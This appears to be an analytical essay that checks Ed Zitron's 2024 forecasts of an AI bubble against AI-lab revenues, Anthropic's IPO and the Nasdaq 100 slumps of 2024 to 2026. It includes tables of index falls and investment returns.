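OpenAI's computing commitments run to the end of the decade, according to 박 (2026), a Korean account of the Journal's report titled *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*. The company is trying to raise $20 billion, and has cut both that amount and its proposed valuation from earlier plans, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles*. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its shares sold at $83 and closed the first day at $97.17, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest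 IPO ever* (2026). By 4 December they were 45% above the sale price.

The second half of forecast 4, that generative AI isn't a hyper-growth market, has failed. OpenAI and Anthropic barely had customers in 2022 and now take in nearly $120 billion a year between them. Amazon Web Services, Zitron's example of a hyper-growth market, took well over a decade to reach $24 billion a quarter. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in all of 2023 and $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of the labs' revenue comes from companies that own part of them, but SoftBank and Microsoft together paid OpenAI $1.2 billion in 2025, at most 9% of its revenue.

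The first half of Zitron's forecast, that generative AI "is not going to change the world", looks much less likely than it did in 2024. One reader of The Argument's critique objects that AI has yet to cure cancer or make the economy grow by 20% a year, as its promoters had suggested it would. That counts against the promoters, but it doesn't show that the technology would amount to little, as Zitron claimed. A technology can fall far short of Altman's promises and still change how a great many people work.

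Companies can still fail in a large market. Anthropic has promised to spend the equivalent of 13 years of revenue at its current rate. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, concludes that its annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars, which is easy if growth continues and very hard if demand for its coding tools is nearly saturated. Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and price cuts and discounts cost the company about $600 million between the two quarters. Zitron's case is strongest here, but it now concerns the scale of the investment, whereas in June 2024 he argued that there would be nothing worth investing in.

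### Absorption, Humane and Rabbit

Zitron imagined in forecast 5 that a large technology company would absorb OpenAI or Anthropic. None has, though one still could after a crash. In June 2024 he was picturing failed start-ups that their backers could quietly fold into a cloud division, but each company is now valued at more than a trillion dollars. A takeover of Anthropic would also need its founders' consent. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share that the founders control carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, while the class of shares that its business partners mainly hold carries almost no votes.

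Zitron did better with two smaller companies. He singled out Humane, which made a pin that users wore on their clothes and talked to, and Rabbit, which made a pocket assistant called the R1, for raising huge sums on vague ideas. HP announced in February 2025 that it would buy most of Humane's assets for $116 million, about half of what investors had put in, and the pins stopped working ten days later. Rabbit was still releasing new software for the R1 in September 2025. These weren't difficult predictions, because reviewers had already panned both devices when Zitron wrote.

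### How Zitron's case changed

Zitron's conclusion has stayed the same since 2024, but his reasons have shifted. In 2024 he stressed the limits of the technology, writing that July that generative AI was "peaking, if it hasn't already peaked". In 2025 he turned to weak demand and bad economics. *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble* (2025) described an industry in which everybody except Nvidia and consultants loses money. By September he saw no route to profit for companies built on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models without "massive, unrealistic price increases". In 2026 he began to argue that the revenue itself might be false.

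The Argument's critique is mainly about this shift. It says Zitron had a reasonable case in 2024, when the tools were expensive and not very useful, so the companies would run out of money unless the models improved a lot, which they then did. It treats his accusations of fraud as a sign that he could no longer win the argument on economics. This is slightly too simple, because he called AI "unprofitable" from the start and still does. But he has rarely told his readers which of his earlier reasons had failed.

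Later evidence has gone against Zitron's accusations about the two companies' revenue. He wrote that OpenAI probably counted free usage as sales, though he admitted he had no proof. The audited accounts he later published show revenue consistent with OpenAI's public statements. He also doubted that Anthropic's monthly revenue could have risen from $700 million in December 2025 to about $2.4 billion in April 2026. Anthropic's prospectus shows an average of nearly $3.9 billion a month for April to June. According to Luu, the journalist Timothy B. Lee checked a spreadsheet in which Zitron had tried to show that Anthropic's 2025 revenue figures were inconsistent. The spreadsheet counted ten days in March twice and treated two months in the autumn as one, and the discrepancy disappeared when Lee corrected these errors.

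The Argument also finds his reasons inconsistent. Zitron says companies are building far more data centres than anyone needs, and that many of them aren't getting built. Both may be true, but the second makes the first less dangerous. He also treats subscribers who use $1,000 or more of computing in a week on a $200-a-month plan as evidence that the whole business loses money, though an all-you-can-eat restaurant can lose money on its hungriest customers and still make a profit overall. The Argument suggests that a better sceptic would ask whether coding alone is a big enough market to pay for all the planned computing, and whether OpenAI and Anthropic will bankrupt each other by replacing models before those models have paid for themselves.

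Luu is harsher, calling Zitron "wrong on the predictions and also wrong on the reasoning". To score Zitron's predictions, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of them without asking for good or bad ones, read or skimmed the posts it linked to, and dropped any prediction that was unfalsifiable or bound to come true. In one of the failed predictions on the list, Zitron thought it implausible that the coding company Cursor could sell for as much as $10 billion, and it sold for $60 billion. In another, he said the AI bubble would pop "No later than Q2 2026".

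Luu acknowledges most of the method's weaknesses. A chatbot chose the sample and one tired person judged it. Luu has corrected a mix-up between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 and expects that other errors remain. Leaving out predictions that were bound to come true also lowers Zitron's score. For example, Luu excluded Zitron's claim that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, because any company that spends more than it earns must do one or the other. That seems fair, but the same rule would exclude most of the undated forecasts in the June 2024 essay. Luu's list is therefore good evidence that Zitron is overconfident when he is specific, but it can't settle whether the vaguer forecast of a crash is right.

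When Vanity Fair asked Zitron about his wrong predictions, he said he had learned a lot in the two years since, according to Nick Heer's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*. He told the Carnegie Endowment that he became suspicious of AI because the big companies kept talking about it without saying how much they made or lost. That was a fair complaint in 2024, but Anthropic has since disclosed much of this information in its prospectus. He also told Bloomberg that customers can't measure what an AI task costs or what they gain from it.

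His most substantial reply is that Anthropic's second-quarter profit came from cheap computing supplied by SpaceX, according to FMTC, a company blog. The next quarter's results partly support him, since Anthropic paid more for computing and made an operating loss. But the donation charges were more than three times as large as the loss, and the company's own adjusted margin, which excludes those charges and staff share awards, was still 15%, down from 19%. Cheap computing therefore probably explains some of the improvement, but not all of it.

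In the Vanity Fair interview, Zitron also said that without the "insane financialization", large language models are probably "a $30 billion-a-year industry". Anthropic alone took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. His estimate could be right only if customers soon stop most of their current spending on AI.

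## Falls in technology shares, and whether the slump of late 2026 is the one forecast

Technology shares fell steeply twice in the year after Zitron's essay and recovered both times. Another steep fall began in October 2026. By 4 December, the latest trading day, shares had regained about a third of what they had lost. The Nasdaq 100, an index of 100 large non-financial companies, is the most useful measure because technology companies make up most of its value.

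### The falls of 2024 and 2025

| Fall in the Nasdaq 100 | Record close | Lowest close | Size | Next record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to August 2024 | 20,675 | 17,867 | 14% | November 2024 |
| February to April 2025 | 22,176 | 17,090 | 23% | June 2025 |

The first fall came two months after the essay. American jobs figures were weak, and a rise in Japanese interest rates forced investors to sell shares they had bought with cheaply borrowed yen. Some investors also doubted that AI spending would pay off. Zitron wrote at the time that the boom might last only one more quarter.

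On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost 17% of its value, nearly $600 billion, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones and had apparently cost far less to train. Zitron argued that DeepSeek had shown that the American companies' spending was unnecessary. This shock was more relevant to his case than the other two, because it raised the question of whether anyone needed so many chips. But the Nasdaq 100 fell only 3% that day and recovered within weeks. Nvidia took until June to recover. The large companies went on to spend more on chips.

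The fall in spring 2025 was a bear market, and President Trump's tariffs were the main cause. Zitron warned that April that OpenAI's need for money endangered the whole technology industry, but shares began to recover on the day Trump suspended most of the tariffs.

### October to December 2026

The Nasdaq 100 reached a record of 31,361 in early October, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026). It fell more than 4% in November and ended the month about 13% below that record, which implies that it had already lost 9% or 10% by the end of October, when Alphabet had its worst day ever.

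The sharpest single fall came on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections. The Nasdaq Composite, which covers nearly every company on the exchange, dropped 5.5% to 24,315. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that this left the index in a correction, 11.9% below its October record. The Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4%, which erased about $2.3 trillion in market value. Nvidia fell 9.3% and its rival AMD 17.3%.

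A week later, on 12 November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, according to GadgetBond's *Jensen Huang returns as NVIDIA CEO after 11 days* (2026). He resigned over an affair with a woman whom American intelligence agencies suspect of spying for China, according to The New Indian Express' *Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO after US government input* (2026). On 17 November the board ruled out his return. On 20 November the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, fell 3.7%, and the Nasdaq Composite dropped below its level at the start of the year, according to the headline of NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell to $124.50, their lowest since May 2025.

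Three days later, after hearing from senior government officials, the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang and said it was confident that he posed no risk to national security. Its investigation continues, according to *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia's shares rose 31% on the day of the vote, and the Nasdaq 100 rose more than 6%.

The relief was brief, and on 25 November the Nasdaq 100 fell almost 5% in early trading, to about 20% below its record. Several news outlets reported that it had entered a bear market or was about to. The index then recovered most of the loss and closed at 26,046.90, down 0.64% on the day, according to trend.at's *US-Börsen* (2026). That close was 17% below the record.

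The index has not been in a bear market by the usual convention, which would have required a close below about 25,090. It traded below that level on 20 and 25 November, but Bloomberg still described the bear market as unconfirmed on the 25th, according to 凤凰网's *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026). The index has stayed well above that level since.

The index closed November at 27,065 and rose further in the first days of December. According to trend.at's *US-Börsen mit deutlichen Abschlägen vor dem Wochenende* (2026), it fell 2.6% to 26,895 on 4 December. That left it 14% below the record, but still up 0.6% for the week and about 6.5% for the year.

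Nvidia led that day's fall, losing 7.8%. Senators had questioned Huang the day before about the affair and the smuggling of Nvidia chips, and a journalist then reported that the company would miss the deadline for its quarterly filing. Nvidia confirmed the delay and disclosed a "material weakness" in its financial controls, a flaw that could let a significant error in its accounts go unnoticed. According to 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026), the company said senior managers had failed to set the right tone and had not reported their relationships as its code of conduct requires.

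### How the causes compare with Zitron's

Zitron expected the bubble to pop because the industry had no large markets left to enter and AI would not become one. The 4 December news about OpenAI's revenue fits this explanation best. Luke Lango, a technology analyst quoted in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*, said that two months without growth challenged the assumption that demand for AI is "exponential". Investors sold shares in the companies that depend most on that demand. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell 12.2%, and Oracle, which has a $300 billion data-centre contract with OpenAI, fell 9.5%.

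But Lango thinks customers are probably moving between AI companies, because Anthropic is still growing. Anthropic's shares rose 4% the same day to a new high. Investors would be unlikely to pay a record price for a company that sells only AI if they had decided that AI was a poor market.

Worries about cash flow and profits also fit Zitron's account, at least as he tells it now. 凤凰网 cites negative cash flow at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon as a main reason for the selling. In 中财网's *美国股市：逢低买盘助美股收窄跌幅* (2026), Eric Diton, who runs an investment firm, listed a possible peak in technology companies' profit growth among the causes. That comes close to the essay's argument, although Diton put Nvidia's troubles first.

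The votes against data centres threaten supply, whereas Zitron forecast too little demand. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that the votes could put up to 30% of the capacity planned for 2028 at risk, according to The Bull's *Nasdaq Composite Moves Red On Year, As Tech Sells Down* (2026). Export controls, another worry that The Bull lists, also limit supply, because they stop Nvidia from selling chips to customers who want them. Either limit would hurt chip makers even if AI were as profitable as its promoters hope.

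Huang's affair, which is unrelated to the essay, explains less of Nvidia's fall than the headlines suggest, because roughly half the drop came before the scandal. The shares peaked near $230 in October and were down to about $182 by 5 November, a week before he resigned. On 4 December, with Huang back in his job, they closed at about $139.

Interest rates probably contributed to the slump over the whole period. Higher rates make profits in the distant future worth less today, which hurts companies that investors value for their growth. Traders put the chance of a rate rise at the Federal Reserve's meeting on 8 and 9 December at about 95%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). However, rising rates can't explain the falls on 5 November and 4 December, because the yield on ten-year government bonds, a common measure of long-term rates,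 fell on both days.

By 25 November six chip companies accounted for more than 60% of the Nasdaq 100's fall, and Nvidia alone for about 23%. The companies whose markets Zitron had called full did much better. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each lost between 2% and 4% on 5 November, and Meta rose 3.4% on 25 November. Investors seem worried that companies have ordered too many chips and data centres, or won't be able to build them all. There is little sign that they think search, social media and cloud computing have stopped growing.

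Zitron could reply that the event that sets off a crash is often not the reason prices were too high. That is true, and a market that loses trillions of dollars in a day over local ballots is fragile in the way he described. But it is easier to show that the market is fragile than to show that he is right about why. If AI spending collapses and share prices fall as a result, his explanation will look much more plausible than it does now.

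### What $1,000 invested on the day of the essay became

The Nasdaq 100 closed at about 18,600 on 3 June 2024. Nvidia closed at $1,150, or $115 in today's shares, because the company split each share into ten on 10 June 2024. The amounts below exclude dividends and fees.

| | Nasdaq 100 fund | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June 2024 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| October 2026 peak | $1,686 | about $2,000 |
| 4 December 2026 | $1,446 | about $1,207 |
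| Further fall needed to return to $1,000 | 31% | about 17% |

The fund has twice fallen below its value on the day of the essay, both times briefly. The holding would have been worth $961 at the low of August 2024 and $919 at the low of April 2025. In the current slump, Nvidia has come closer than the fund to losing its gain since the essay. At $124.50 a share on 20 November, the Nvidia holding was worth $1,083.

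The table also settles the essay's claim that the bubble "has begun to deflate" already. The index rose 69% from there to its record.

### How much credit a forecast of a fall deserves

The Nasdaq 100 has fallen at least 10% from a recent high in every calendar year since 2018. Someone who knew nothing about the technology industry could have forecast a correction on the day Zitron published, without giving a date, and been right by 2 August 2024.

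Even a correct forecast of a bear market deserves little credit, because bear markets are fairly common. The index had four between 2018 and 2025, or about one every two years: in late 2018, early 2020, 2022 and spring 2025. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within *t* years is 1 − e^(−t/2), which comes to 71% after two and a half years, 92% after five and more than 99% after ten. Those were unusually rough years, and the index had only one bear market between 2003 and 2017. At a lower rate, the next one would probably take longer to arrive, but a forecast with no deadline could still come true.

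A forecast of a bear market would also have come true already, in April 2025, because of tariffs. Counting any fall of 20% as a success for Zitron would therefore credit him for one that his argument gave no reason to expect.

Zitron forecast something worse than this slump, and "catastrophic" ought to mean a fall that markets rarely have. The Nasdaq 100 has lost half its value only twice since it began in 1985, in the dot-com crash of 2000 to 2002 and the financial crisis of 2007 to 2008. A fall of that size from the October record would take it to about 15,700, 42% below its latest close. The slump has not been catastrophic for the wider economy so far either. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, the first monthly fall in four months, but unemployment was 4%, its lowest since January 2025.

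### Early or wrong

Zitron doesn't claim that the slump is the crash he forecast. "The bubble is yet to burst," he wrote on 20 November 2026, though he thinks the crash is coming. This fits the test he set in August 2024, because the large cloud companies haven't cut their AI spending.

Zitron objects to the saying that being early is the same as being wrong. The saying is close to true for a trader who bets on a fall, because the losses may become unbearable before the fall arrives. But Zitron is a critic, and a critic can see that a business rests on bad assumptions without knowing when investors will notice. A delay can also make the eventual damage worse, because companies keep investing in the meantime.

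His critics answer, correctly, that he has called the top repeatedly since 2024. In June 2024 he said the bubble was deflating, that August he gave the boom perhaps another quarter, and he later said the bubble would pop "No later than Q2 2026". The Nasdaq 100 set its record about three months after that deadline. Because he gave dates, Zitron cannot rely on the otherwise good defence that nobody can time a crash.

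Zitron's undated forecast could still prove right, as an earlier warning did after years of seeming wrong. In December 1996 Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve, asked whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed share prices too high. The Nasdaq Composite was at about 1,300. It nearly quadrupled by March 2000, then fell to 1,114 in October 2002, so even people who had bought on the day of the speech and held until then lost money. For people who bought on the day of Zitron's warning to lose money too, the Nasdaq 100 would have to fall below 18,600.
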